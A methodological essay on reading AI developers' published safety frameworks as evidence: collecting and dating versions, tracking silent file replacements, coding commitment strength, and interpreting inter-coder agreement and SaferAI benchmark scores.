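# What AI developers' published safety documents can and cannot show

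## The documents and the four questions put to them

A safety framework is a standing public document in which an AI developer sets out how it will assess and manage severe risks from its most capable models, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon or attack critical infrastructure. It typically covers which dangerous abilities the company will test for, which results would require it to act, what it would then do, and who inside the company decides. Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI calls its the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind calls its the Frontier Safety Framework. Historians, policy analysts, watchdog groups and regulators all use these texts as evidence, sometimes of what a company has promised and sometimes of what it does. The two uses need different support, and failing to distinguish them causes much confusion.

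The nonprofit METR, which tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, introduced the concept of a safety framework in 2023, and Anthropic published the first one that September. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish one, and four more joined later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve developers that had published one by December 2025: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. There were still twelve when Zhu collected the 43 public versions of the frameworks for *Silent Revision* (2026).

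Deciding which documents count as frameworks takes some judgement. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a running index of the documents, at one stage listed eleven frameworks and put two other signatories in a separate group. IBM had summarised its existing governance practices without publishing a framework for severe risks, and Samsung's framework was about AI that runs on its devices. A looser definition would have included both, for a total of thirteen.

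The twelve documents also have less in common than their shared label suggests. According to METR's comparison, all of them describe safeguards for released models, some arrangement for accountability, and a way of updating the text. Only nine define capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which a model would need stronger protection. Eight state conditions for halting development, and seven describe testing meant to bring out a model's full capabilities. Cohere's framework deals largely with harms such as malware and discriminatory outputs, rather than the catastrophes that Anthropic's and OpenAI's documents address.

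Developers publish several other kinds of document around the framework:

- Companion documents appear alongside it. Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework, written with California's disclosure law in view, is one. Zhu collected nine such texts, because a commitment that disappears from a framework may have moved to a companion.
- A system card comes out with one model and describes the tests and safeguards for that model at that time. Zhu leaves system cards out of the collection for this reason: they report how a company applied its rules on one occasion.
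- A risk report gives the developer's own argued assessment of how much danger its models pose at a given date. It may cover several models at once.
- Announcement posts accompany a new framework or a new version. They are often where a company explains what it has changed.

A framework consists mostly of rules for the future, such as "We will test our models for cyberattack skills," which the company can later keep or break. A system card mostly describes what has already happened, so a claim like "We tested this model for cyberattack skills" is true or false on the day of publication.

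### Four questions

Readers of these documents tend to run four questions together:

1. What did the company publish?
2. What rules did it adopt internally?
3. What do its people do?
4. Does what they do reduce the risk?

Suppose a developer publishes the sentence "We test every new model for help with biological weapons before release." This is a public commitment, but the company's internal procedure may exempt any model that managers class as a minor update, which would make the rule staff follow narrower than the published one. Even if the internal rule has no such exemption, a team on a deadline may release a model first and test it the week after. And even if the team always tests on time, the test may be a set of multiple-choice questions that reveals little about practical help in a laboratory, in which case following the rule would leave the danger about the same.

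xAI supplies a real case of the first gap. METR's index carried the company's Risk Management Framework with the word "Draft" in its title, and publishing a draft leaves open whether anyone has adopted it. The version that METR quoted in December 2025 was no longer a draft, but in it xAI describes thresholds and procedures that it "may utilize". California's legislature evidently saw the difference, since its law requires large developers to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework, as separate verbs.

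Each question also needs a different kind of evidence. An archived copy shows what the company published. Internal policies and approvals would show what it adopted, and test logs or witnesses would show what people did. The effect on risk depends on facts about models, attackers and safeguards that no company record can establish on its own.

### What a document is evidence of

Social scientists and historians study this kind of material with a method usually called document analysis. Dalglish, Khalid and McMahon (2020), in *Document analysis in health policy research*, describe it as a systematic procedure for reviewing documents, useful on its own for studying a policy's content and stronger when combined with interviews and observation. They advise researchers to favour official texts to learn what a policy contains, and informal papers (minutes, memos, drafts with tracked changes) to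 learn how people arrived at it. Nearly all the public material on AI safety frameworks is official.

The most widely taught checklist for assessing any evidence comes from the sociologist John Scott's *A Matter of Record* (1990), which proposes four tests: authenticity, credibility, representativeness and meaning. A safety framework does well on some of these tests but raises unusual difficulties on others.

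The question of authenticity is whether the evidence is genuine and of known origin. A file from the developer's own website is unlikely to be forged, but it may be incomplete. Zhu reports that the only public version of Naver's 2024 framework is an English summary page. Authorship is less clear, because the company publishes the text under its own name and outsiders rarely know who drafted it or whether the people who run the tests contributed.

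The question of credibility is whether the evidence is free from error and distortion, which Scott divides into accuracy and sincerity. When a company makes a promise, the promise can be insincere but not inaccurate, and readers cannot observe sincerity directly. The present tense adds to the problem because it can make a promise look like a report of what the company does. In its framework, OpenAI writes "We do not deploy models that reach a High capability threshold" until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. This sentence states a rule, so it is not evidence that OpenAI holds models back in practice.

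Representativeness is whether the evidence is typical of its kind. Scott accepts atypical evidence as long as the researcher knows how far it is from typical and limits the conclusions to match. A finding about twelve frameworks therefore applies only to those twelve companies. When METR's index listed eleven frameworks, seven signatories of the Seoul commitments, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, had yet to publish one, and developers that never signed are missing altogether. Each company also chooses which text to release and keeps most of its working papers to itself.

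The question of meaning is whether the evidence is clear and what it tells the reader. Developers can use the same word for different things. In the versions that METR quoted in December 2025, OpenAI rates a model "High" if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, and reserves "Critical" for more dangerous capabilities. Microsoft's "Critical" already includes a model that significantly lowers the barriers for a low-skilled person to develop and deliver a known threat. Google DeepMind calls all its thresholds "Critical Capability Levels". So the claim that no model has reached the critical level would mean something different at each of the three companies, and a table that matched their thresholds by label would mislead readers.

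Scott also disagrees with Sidney and Beatrice Webb, early British social researchers who ranked papers that an organisation writes to do its own work above papers written to inform others. He objects that bias and error occur in both. A safety framework does not fit neatly into either category. Developers present it as the rules their staff work by, but they also write it for governments, customers and critics, so readers should not assume it is candid.

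Even a text that passed all four tests would be limited evidence of conduct. In *Analysing Documentary Realities*, the sociologists Paul Atkinson and Amanda Coffey warn against treating official records as firm evidence of what they report. People make and circulate records for their own purposes, which shape the contents. For example, if an employee fills in a timesheet to satisfy the accounting rules, the timesheet is better evidence of those rules than of the hours the employee worked.

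Accurate documents can still mislead a reader about motive, as happened in a study of child health policy in Niger that Dalglish and colleagues retell. Researchers gathered 103 documents to learn why the country had expanded community treatment of childhood illness nationwide. Nearly all the papers on the programme carried graphs of progress towards the United Nations goal on child mortality, which made the goal look like the motive. Interviews and observation showed that officials' practical knowledge and their sense of duty to save children's lives had mattered at least as much, and that the goal had served mainly to direct international fundraising and satisfy donors.

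A table of thresholds in a safety framework is strong evidence that the company published those thresholds, fair evidence of what it thought its audience wanted to see, and weak evidence that testers consult the table before a release.

### Decoupling

Sociologists call a gap between an organisation's formal rules and its practice "decoupling". In *Institutionalized Organizations*, Meyer and Rowan (1977) offered a theory of why it arises. They argued that many formal structures (the blueprints of offices, programmes, goals and policies) exist because the surrounding society expects them, whereas the prevailing view at the time was that they exist to coordinate day-to-day work. An organisation with the proper policies fares better in public opinion, under the law and when courts judge negligence, whether or not its work improves.

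The general rules an organisation has adopted fit particular cases badly, and strict inspection would only create a public record of the mismatches. So managers inspect lightly, keep goals vague, and leave professionals to sort out the work among themselves. The formal structure survives because nobody checks too closely whether it matches the work being done.

Parts of this argument apply fairly directly to AI developers. Meyer and Rowan expected decoupling where outsiders struggle to judge the output, as with schools and research and development units. A customer can tell whether a coding assistant works, but can hardly tell whether a company has prevented a catastrophe. They also expected organisations in one industry to look alike on paper while differing in practice. METR found that all twelve frameworks provide for accountability, but the developers' practices could still be quite different.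 Meyer and Rowan's remark that hospitals "treat, not cure" patients is relevant to the last of the four questions, because staff can follow an accepted procedure faithfully without anyone checking whether it achieves its purpose.

The Swedish organisation theorist Brunsson (1986) divides the gap further in *Organizing for Inconsistencies*. He argues that an organisation facing conflicting demands can satisfy one group with talk, another with decisions and a third with what it produces. His example is a city government where many investments were wanted but there was money for about one. Before an election, its leading politicians put a school at the top of a list of 44 projects and campaigned on building it as soon as possible. A few weeks after the election, the same politicians ranked it next to last. The budget a month later left the school out and funded four other projects. Over the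 next year the city carried out one of those four, a new town hall.

Talk corresponds closely to the published text, decisions to the adopted rules, and products to the conduct, which are the subjects of the first three questions. A historian who had only the campaign speeches would have recorded a school, and one who also had the budget would have recorded four projects, three of which the city did not carry out that year.

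Brunsson calls such output "hypocritical", but the word describes the organisation. Its individual members need not be inconsistent, because partly independent departments can each produce a different part of the output. Crilly, Zollo and Hansen (2012) conclude from 169 interviews with company executives that managers need not intend decoupling, which can result from attempts to learn under conflicting and quickly changing demands. Proof that an AI company's practice falls short of its framework would therefore not settle whether anyone meant to deceive. *Forms of Talk-Action-Inconsistency* uses the term "reverse coupling" for a stronger form of inconsistency, in which actions counteract ambitious official talk and thereby compensate for it.

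The theory is easy to overuse. A sceptic can call a framework ceremonial whether it is vague, because it binds nobody, or detailed, because it makes a good display. If both kinds of text count as confirmation, the text is not evidence that the framework is ceremonial. The possibility of decoupling is a reason to look for evidence of practice, and only that evidence can show whether a particular developer has decoupled its rules from its work.

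A developer's practice can also be better than its public documents suggest. Meyer and Rowan noticed that committed staff in decoupled organisations take on "making things work out backstage" by coordinating informally, often outside the rules. An AI developer has further reasons to publish less than it does in practice. Its lawyers may prefer "may" to "will" for a test that engineers run every time, because a firm promise creates liability if they ever skip it. Security staff may not want attackers to read about their defences.

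A practice's absence from a framework is only weak evidence that the developer doesn't follow it. IBM had governance practices it could summarise before it had any framework. Of the twelve developers in METR's comparison, five published nothing about testing for a model's full capabilities. Some of those five may not do this testing, and others may do it as thoroughly as the seven that described it.

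## Collecting every version and fixing its date

The safety framework on a company's website today may differ from the one posted when the company released a particular model. Finding out what the company had promised at that point requires the earlier text and a reliable date for it. Zhu collected these texts for all twelve developers in September 2026, and the corpus shows how to do this and what problems arise.

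### Listing the versions

Zhu listed each developer's versions before downloading anything. Zhu started with the company's framework page and version history, then checked its announcement posts, and then the captures in the Internet Archive, a nonprofit library that saves dated copies of web pages. A company's own pages are the best evidence of what it regards as a version, but they often leave out files that the company replaced without comment. A researcher usually needs the archive to find those files.

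A gap in the numbering is not evidence of a missing published version. Meta's earliest public framework is numbered 1.1, but Meta (2025) calls it "the first iteration of our Frontier AI Framework". Meta may have had a version 1.0 internally, but nothing shows that it published one.

Searching by title is also unreliable. xAI renamed its Risk Management Framework the Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework in December 2025, and Meta renamed its Frontier AI Framework the Advanced AI Scaling Framework in April 2026, so a search for the old titles would miss the newer texts. Different documents can also have the same title. Microsoft's safety framework and a companion document that OpenAI published in May 2026 are both called "Frontier Governance Framework".

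Texts in different languages need separate entries. Zhu describes Naver's 2024 framework as public only in an English summary, but the corpus's file list also includes two Korean pages with the same date. A researcher should read those pages before concluding that Naver made no commitment on a given point in 2024.

### What trackers do

Several organisations watch policy pages and log the changes. Zhu used their logs to find candidate versions, but accepted one only with evidence from a primary source.

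The work closest to this subject is the Watchtower, where the Midas Project, a nonprofit, records edits to AI companies' policies, including unannounced ones. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes the Watchtower as tracking both changes and violations. Anyone with both versions of a policy can check a change, but a claimed violation also depends on how the Midas Project read the rule and what it knew about the company's conduct.

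Trackers can stop recording changes. Open Terms Archive, which records the terms of online services, began its first collection on generative AI in September 2023 as part of a research project at the Sciences Po law school. Volunteers took it over when the research ended, and it covered 141 documents from 48 services until 1 December 2025. A newer collection, started in November 2025, checks 56 documents from 12 services twice a day. If only the older collection covered a service, the lack of logged changes after December 2025 does not show that its terms stayed the same. The newer collection runs from a server in Germany and covers the European Union, and companies may publish different terms elsewhere.

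Automated trackers can also report changes that were never made to the policy. The commercial service ConductAtlas, on its page *Meta Frontier AI Framework*, counted 27 "important changes" between July and early October 2026. It described seven of them only as a modified sentence, and nearly all the others concerned news headlines on the same web page, such as one about WhatsApp group chats. The monitored text was only 22 sentences long, so the service was evidently tracking a page about the framework rather than the framework itself. When a headline about alerts for parents replaced one about an image generator in July, ConductAtlas (2026) reported a shift in the framework's examples "from image generation capabilities to safety and parental notification functionality".

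Better tools may reduce such errors. *Transparency Hub Is Now Open Source* (2026) announces that Harvard's Applied Social Media Lab has released the code behind its archive of policies from over 300 social media companies, and encourages others to adapt it. The lab also uses AI to check the quality of each new capture. Anyone citing a change to a company's document still has to open the document first.

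### How web archives err

The closest precedent for Zhu's method is *Privacy Policies over Time*, in which Amos, Acar and colleagues (2021) used a crawler to collect 1,071,488 English-language privacy policies from the Internet Archive. The policies came from more than 130,000 websites and spanned over two decades. The researchers validated the captures and checked their quality before analysing them. Because the texts were dated, they could show that policies had doubled in length over twenty years and trace the effect of the EU's data protection law, which a single snapshot would not have allowed. Quality control is easier for a researcher with a few dozen frameworks, who can open every file, but the Internet Archive has the same weaknesses.

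One problem is missing captures. *More Data Types More Problems* (2023), which reused the privacy-policy collection, reports an average of 8.4 captures per website. That number may partly reflect how the researchers collected the pages, but with captures this infrequent, a company could change a text and change it back between two of them.

Captures show only that a replacement happened between the last capture of the old text and the first capture of the new one. That range is sometimes narrow. Anthropic dated version 2.1 of its framework 31 March 2025, and Zhu has one file from 1 April and a slightly different one from 2 April, so the switch can be dated to within about a day. If the nearest captures had been from January and June, the range would have been five months.

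An archive may have no captures of a framework's current address only because the company used to keep the file somewhere else. For *PolicyLR*, a 2024 study of privacy policies, researchers looked for versions from before 2018 and found that several of the current addresses had not existed in 2017 because the websites had since moved. They had to go to archived copies of the homepages and follow the links by hand. Old reference lists often preserve the earlier address.

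An archived page can also mix material from different dates. A browser assembles a web page from many files, and an archive's crawler seldom saves them all at the same moment. *A Framework for Evaluation of Composite Memento Temporal Coherence* (2014) gives the example of a weather forecast page from December 2004. The archive displayed the page under a single date and time, although it had captured five of the embedded files at other times. Similarly, if a safety framework's table of thresholds is a separate image, the archived page could show a new table beside old text.

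A PDF is a single file, so all of it is captured at once, but the link to it from an archived page may open a copy captured on a different date. If the archive has no copy of the PDF from the day it captured the page, the link usually opens the nearest one by date. A reader who opens a company's page as it stood in February and clicks through to the framework may get a copy from late March. The date to record is therefore the PDF's own capture date.

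### What a hash proves

Zhu stored each file as published, along with its extracted plain text, source and hash. A hash is a short string of characters computed from a file's contents. SHA-256, the type Zhu used, produces 64 characters. Identical files always have the same hash, and changing even a comma produces a different one. Nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same hash, so anyone who obtains a file later can compare hashes to confirm that it is the one Zhu read.

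The hash doesn't show who wrote the file or when it first appeared. For that, a researcher still needs the company's page or a dated archive capture. Zhu also compared the files with nine passages quoted with page references in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), and all nine matched. This is evidence that the files are the ones other researchers were reading.

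A saved page's hash can change when the policy has not. In early September 2026, OpenAI replaced a related article on its Frontier Governance Framework web page, and ConductAtlas (2026) recorded a new hash although the document's text was the same. Hashing the extracted text as well as the original file helps to distinguish rewording from layout changes.

But extracted text can omit or repeat content, so the collection also has to keep the original files. When Google DeepMind corrected a link in its framework in March 2025, the extracted text did not show the new destination. The text extracted from OpenAI's April 2025 framework contains one claim twice because the PDF had a second copy of the words on top of the first.

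### What the corpus contains

Zhu's manifest, the list of everything in the corpus, has 52 rows for nine companion documents and 43 framework files. The framework files consist of 31 distinct versions, nine replacement files that kept an old version label, and three Korean-language texts from Naver.

Zhu retrieved 35 files from the companies and 14 from the Internet Archive, but could not retrieve three others known to have existed. Zhu also mentions one file from a gated portal. Counting it separately would bring the total to 53, but the manifest seems to include it among the 35.

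Only seven developers have published two or more versions. Anthropic has nine, xAI five and Google DeepMind four, while OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft and Naver have two each. Amazon, Cohere, G42, Magic and NVIDIA have one each. Findings about how frameworks change over time therefore come from those seven companies, and a large share of the versions are Anthropic's.

### Files replaced under the same label

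Nine times, a company replaced a file with a different one without changing the version label. Two people who downloaded "version 2.0" could therefore have different documents. The dates below come from Zhu's labels for the replacement files.

| Framework | Replacement | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Magic 1.0 | 20 July 2024 | Newer models' scores as background to a testing trigger |
| Anthropic 2.0 | 1 November 2024 | A link to version 1.0 added |
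| Google DeepMind 2.0 | 13 February 2025 | Spelling of a contributor's surname |
| Microsoft v1 | 26 February 2025 | Garbled words repaired |
| Google DeepMind 2.0 | 28 March 2025 | A page added to record a corrected link |
| Meta 1.1 | 28 March 2025 | Scope, trigger for non-release and smaller edits |
| Anthropic 2.1 | 2 April 2025 | One line dropped from the table of contents |
| OpenAI v2 | 11 June 2025 | Punctuation, and the duplicated words removed |
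| xAI, August 2025 | 22 August 2025 | "AISI" removed from a list of organisations |

These nine files involved eight version labels because Google DeepMind replaced the file under one label twice. For seven of the eight labels, Zhu's copy of the original text came from the Internet Archive.

Most of the edits are trivial, but the xAI edit is less clearly so. xAI had listed AISI, the usual abbreviation for a government AI safety or security institute, among the organisations with which it identified topics for its biological-weapons filter. Zhu judged that removing the name did not alter a commitment, but a historian of xAI's relations with governments would still want to know that the name was there for two days.

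Meta's replacement was more substantial. The company published version 1.1 on 3 February 2025 and later replaced the file without changing the version number or the date. Zhu found no published account of the change. AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, holds an unofficial plain-text copy of the February wording, which contains the phrases Zhu lists as altered.

The February text applied to forthcoming Meta models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". Meta deleted "match or" in the replacement, so by late March the text no longer covered a new Meta model that was only as capable as the best existing ones.

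Meta also changed the condition for withholding a model. In February it promised not to release a model externally if tests showed it gave significant help towards "realization of a catastrophic outcome". The new wording refers instead to significant help towards a threat scenario, Meta's term for a description of how an attacker might cause such an outcome. Meta explains elsewhere in the framework that someone could carry out a threat scenario and still be unable to cause the catastrophe, because other barriers remained. The new condition would therefore require Meta to withhold some models that the old one did not. Taken literally, the two edits together made the rule stricter but applied it to fewer models.

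Meta may simply have been correcting inconsistencies. The February glossary already defined frontier AI as models that "exceed" the most advanced ones, and did not mention models that match them. The February table of thresholds already barred the release of a model that gave significant help towards a threat scenario. Meta also changed "internal deployment" to "closed deployment", the glossary's term. The replacement resolved conflicts that had been in the framework from the start, but the public record does not show which wording Meta's staff had been using. A citation to "version 1.1, February 2025" is ambiguous unless it specifies the file.

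Zhu calls a change material if it alters a commitment's scope, threshold, responsible actor, strength, disclosure or consequence. In the paper's main text, Zhu counts two of the nine file replacements as material, but the two material changes marked in the detailed table are both in Meta's file. The table is the better guide, so the count should be one file with two material changes.

### Versions that are no longer available

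The three texts Zhu could not retrieve are all earlier versions of one companion document, Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework. Anthropic dated them 19 December 2025, 2 March 2026 and 8 June 2026. When Zhu looked, the company's portal offered only version 2, dated 24 July 2026.

According to the changelog for the whole series in Version 2, Anthropic revised its risk tiers in all four categories in March. In June it revised the thresholds for automated AI research and for producing novel chemical or biological weapons, and in July it revised the automated research threshold again. Without the earlier texts, nobody outside Anthropic can tell whether these revisions raised or lowered the thresholds, or whether the changelog is complete.

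Zhu describes the old texts as "withdrawn" because they were missing from the portal. Anthropic may have removed them deliberately, or the portal may show only the latest file by default. Customers, regulators or watchdogs may still have copies. Descriptions by people who read an early version are a partial substitute. Gallagher, writing in spring 2026, called the document much thinner than the Responsible Scaling Policy and objected that it attached no binding safeguards to its risk tiers. Her summary is evidence of the document's general character, but she does not quote the thresholds that Anthropic later revised.

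It is best to save each document on the day it appears, especially if it is behind a login or request form that a web archive's crawler may not get past.

### Drafts and betas

Published drafts and betas differ in how far they count as a company's rules. OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework (Beta) on 18 December 2023 and replaced it with version 2 on 15 April 2025. There are good reasons to read the beta as OpenAI's public commitment during those sixteen months. OpenAI had no other published framework, and METR's index listed the beta as the company's policy. Version 2 also has a changelog with twelve items on how it differs from the beta, so OpenAI itself treated the beta as the previous version.

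The case for xAI's draft is weaker, although METR's index listed it too. xAI published a draft on 10 February 2025 and a slightly different one ten days later, but released a version without the word "draft" only in August. Gallagher describes the draft as largely placeholders and treats the August text as six months late by the deadline xAI had set itself for its Seoul commitment. Zhu counted 42 commitments in the draft, but Zhu's definition of a commitment includes sentences about what a company "may" do, so the count is compatible with Gallagher's description.

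Whether to include the draft depends on the research question. The draft is good evidence of what xAI was willing to publish in February 2025, but not that xAI had adopted a framework by then. The collection should record each document's status in a separate column so that researchers can repeat an analysis without the drafts. Two of the twelve version pairs that Zhu compared in detail start from an xAI draft.

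Databases can make a document's status look more settled than it is. AGORA lists Meta's framework as both "proposed" and "enacted" on 3 February 2025, labels that suit a law better than a company policy. Meta published the text that day, but the "enacted" label is not evidence of when its staff began to follow it. The publication date and the date the rules took effect should be in separate columns, with the second left blank until the company or an internal record provides it.

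## Reading what a sentence commits the company to

Once researchers have the right version of a framework, they need to work out what the company promises in it. The promises are mixed in with definitions, background on the risks and reports of past work. Researchers separate them by coding the text, which means they divide it into units and label each one according to written rules, called a codebook, so that someone else can check the labels.

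### Dividing a framework into commitments

Zhu's unit of analysis is the commitment. A sentence counts as one if its subject is the company or a named role within it, and it either uses a verb of commitment (anything from "must" to "may") or describes a practice in the present tense. Conditional promises count, but definitions, descriptions of the risks, other people's obligations and reports of a single past test do not.

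One sentence can contain several commitments. Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, quote a sentence about competitors. If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" that another developer has produced a system with High or Critical capability, OpenAI "could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards" it requires in that area. OpenAI may do so only if it judges that the overall risk of severe harm will not meaningfully increase, publicly acknowledges the change, keeps its own safeguards stronger than the competitor's, and shares information to support that claim.

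This statement permits OpenAI to lower its safeguards and sets four requirements that apply if it does, including a firm promise to tell the public. A coder who treated the statement as a single unit might record only the weak "could" and miss that promise.

The number of commitments in a framework depends on how finely the person counting divides the text. Zhu traced 73 commitments from version 1.0 of Anthropic's framework and 33 from version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's, but the difference doesn't show that Anthropic promised twice as much.

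For each commitment, the coder can then record five things:

- the actor, meaning who has to do something
- the trigger, meaning the event or test result that makes the commitment apply
- the action
- the strength, meaning how firmly the company binds itself
- the consequence, meaning what changes for the model or the company as a result

### The ladder of strength

Zhu divides strength into four levels. The first three examples below come from frameworks quoted or described in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025).

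| Rung | Wording | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest | must, will, commit to, or a practice in the present tense | Google DeepMind 2.0: the safety case "will be updated through red-teaming" |
| Second | intend to, aim to, expect to | Google DeepMind aims to inform governments if a model poses a material risk to public safety |
| Third | may, could, consider | xAI, August 2025: "we may notify" law enforcement |
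| Weakest | recommend, encourage | Anthropic 3.0's recommendations for the industry |

(A safety case is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe, and red-teaming is testing by people who play the attacker.)

The verb is a good first guide to how strong a commitment is, but companies can weaken a promise elsewhere in the sentence. G42 commits to seeking outside advice on its assessments "as deemed appropriate", so G42 decides whether the promise applies. OpenAI writes that its internal Safety Advisory Group "will strive to" recommend actions that disrupt as little as possible. The "will" belongs on the top rung, but OpenAI is promising only that the group will try. Coding the trigger and action separately from the verb catches both problems, as well as changes that keep the same verb. According to Zhu, most of the material changes in the corpus are changes of scope, actor and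 consequence.

Zhu treats a list after "including" as binding. Under this rule, a company that writes "We test for severe risks, including cyberattacks and biological weapons" has promised to test for at least those two. Zhu treats items after "for example" or "such as" as illustrations, so removing one would leave the promise unchanged.

The rule is consistent with a standard presumption in legal drafting that "include" introduces a non-exhaustive list. But the rule is a convention for keeping coding consistent, and a company's drafters may never have heard of it. They may have used "including" and "such as" interchangeably.

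A single change can involve both kinds of wording. Google DeepMind once set a threshold at AI that was "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x)" research progress relative to 2020–2024 rates, and later replaced this with acceleration from "historical rates". Zhu codes the change as a weakening. The doubling was only an example, so under the list rule its removal alone would not count. But the dates were part of the threshold, and without them nobody can tell which historical rate to use.

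### One sentence coded in full

"Where necessary," OpenAI writes in its April 2025 framework, "the Board may reverse a decision and/or mandate a revised course of action."

| Field | Code | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | OpenAI's board of directors | Whether the full board must act, or its Safety and Security Committee, which the previous sentence makes responsible for oversight |
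| Trigger | "Where necessary" | What makes a reversal necessary, and who judges that |
| Action | Reverse a decision by OpenAI's leadership or order a different course | Whether the board would act before a model's release |
| Strength | "may", the third rung | Whether the board would ever use the power |
| Consequence | The leadership's decision no longer applies | What would happen to a model already in use |

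Strength is the hardest field to code. In "we may notify law enforcement", "may" leaves the company free to decide whether to do so. In the sentence about the board, "may" gives one group of people authority over another, which is the usual way for companies to put a power in writing. The ladder puts both sentences on the same rung, so a coder should record that the board sentence grants a power.

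### Agreement between coders

A codebook isn't much use if two people applying it separately get different results. The obvious check is to count how often they agree, but coders can agree by luck, especially when one label is much more common than the others. Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic named after the methodologist Klaus Krippendorff, corrects for this:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

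Perfect agreement gives an alpha of 1, and agreement no better than chance gives about 0.

Suppose two coders each label the same ten sentences "firm" or "discretionary" and disagree on two of them. The observed disagreement is 0.2. To find the disagreement expected by chance, imagine putting all twenty labels into a bag and drawing two. If ten are "firm" and ten are "discretionary", the probability that the two differ is 2 × (10/20) × (10/19) = 0.526. Alpha is 1 − 0.2/0.526, or 0.62.

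If the coders again disagree on two sentences, but eighteen of the twenty labels are "firm", the expected disagreement falls to 2 × (18/20) × (2/19) = 0.189, and alpha is 1 − 0.2/0.189, or about −0.06. The coders still agree on 80% of the sentences. But each calls one sentence discretionary, and they pick different ones, so there is no evidence that they can reliably recognise a discretionary sentence.

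In Zhu's study, fresh instances of a language model re-coded 249 disputed commitments without seeing the earlier codes. They agreed with Zhu's codes on 93% of judgements about whether a change was material, but alpha was only 0.43 because 93% of the changes were material, which made chance agreement high.

Krippendorff sets an alpha of 0.667 as the minimum for even tentative conclusions. In a separate check, two other models each coded a sample of fifty commitments. Their agreement with Zhu's codes was 0.94 and 1.00 on whether a change was material, and 0.92 on whether the company had kept, strengthened or weakened the commitment. On whether the company's own account had identified the change, agreement was only 0.59 and 0.60, both below Krippendorff's minimum. So the codebook is more reliable for coding what changed than for coding what the company announced.

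High agreement between coders doesn't show that a codebook measures the right thing. If coders had to label every sentence containing "will" as firm, two careful people would agree, wrongly, that "We will consider testing" is firm.

The coders in Zhu's checks all used the same codebook, and all were language models from Anthropic's Claude family. Zhu, whose own hypothesis was being tested, wrote the rules and settled the disputed cases, and no other person coded the text independently. Zhu acknowledges this and has released the materials so that others can code the text themselves. Zhu also ran 2,130 checks of the quotations against the original texts, but a coder can quote a sentence accurately and still misread it.

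A better test would use readers who have never seen the codebook. Researchers could ask compliance lawyers, or staff who apply such rules, what particular sentences oblige a company to do. If most of them treated "such as" lists as binding, Zhu's list rule would be wrong even though coders could apply it consistently.

### Scoring frameworks against a benchmark

Coding individual commitments doesn't show whether a framework leaves out something important. Stelling and colleagues, who worked at SaferAI, address this by scoring all twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups. A framework can score 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100% on each criterion, and "we may consider" scores lower than "we will". One researcher did the initial scoring for three groups and another did it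 for the fourth, governance. Two more reviewed all the scores.

The paper's title and scores have changed between versions. These are the results in the third:

| Group of criteria | Median | Highest company | Best provisions combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | OpenAI, 32% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | OpenAI, 28% | 28% |
| Treating risks | 21% | Anthropic, 41% | 54% |
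| Governance | 20% | Anthropic, 49% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | Anthropic, 34% | 51% |

Even within this version, some figures in the discussion differ from those in the main table. G42's governance score is 42% in one and 38% in the other, so anyone citing a score should say where it came from. Anthropic's scores are for version 2.2 of its policy, not version 3.0.

The last column shows what a company would score if it adopted the strongest provision among the twelve for each criterion. This is the paper's most useful result because it answers the objection that the benchmark is impossible to meet. At least one company has already published each provision. The gap is widest in governance, where companies can borrow from banking or aviation. For risk analysis, even the combined score is only 28%, and Stelling and colleagues suggest that the necessary methods may not exist yet.

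On 24 of the 65 criteria, the highest score belongs to a company outside the five that Stelling and colleagues consider most advanced. These companies may have good ideas for the leaders to copy. A less encouraging possibility, which would explain some of the gap, is that they find ambitious promises easier to make because they face less pressure to carry them out.

The percentages measure how much of what the benchmark asks for appears in a company's texts, not how much risk the company has removed. The median of 18% is low, but Stelling and colleagues deliberately chose a demanding benchmark. Small differences in rank also mean little. Meta scores 21% and Google DeepMind 20%, a gap that would disappear if the scorers moved about three criteria of average weight by one 25-point step each. The reviewers revised scores until few disagreements remained, so the published scores don't show how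 often people scoring separately would agree.

The method also gives a company credit for describing a process but doesn't test whether the process is any good. A company could promise outside audits, choose auditors with little expertise, and still score well.

Stelling and colleagues also found that some commitments had weakened. In February 2025 xAI committed to having outside red teams test its safeguards and to notifying law enforcement "immediately" in certain cases. By August it had dropped the promise of external testing and wrote only that it "may" notify law enforcement. Google DeepMind replaced the names of three councils responsible for oversight with "appropriate governance function". It also changed its statement that the safety case "will be updated" to "may be updated if deemed necessary".

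The xAI example shows how dividing a document into units affects a comparison. Stelling and colleagues compare the old promise of external testing with a new sentence saying that xAI may give outside red teams unredacted versions of its publications. Zhu treats that sentence as a separate commitment about disclosure and compares the testing promise with a different sentence, which no longer includes the outside party. Both conclude that xAI weakened the commitment, but a reader would need to check different passages to verify each conclusion.

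Google DeepMind's new wording on safety cases also earned it 75% for monitoring whether safeguards keep working, the highest score of the twelve companies. The new sentence was weaker than the one it replaced but still better on this measure than anything the other companies had published. Readers need both a comparison of versions and a score to see how a commitment has changed and how it ranks against those of other companies.

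Stelling and colleagues are cautious about what these changes imply, because a company might have learned that the old rule was badly designed, or its practice might differ from its text. A gap between a company's text and its practice can also make its score too low or, if it breaks detailed promises, too high. They give the example of xAI, which released its Grok 4 model without a model card despite having committed to share evaluation results. They think that without independent audits, outsiders can't tell which companies' scores are too high or too low.

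### Asking what the text permits

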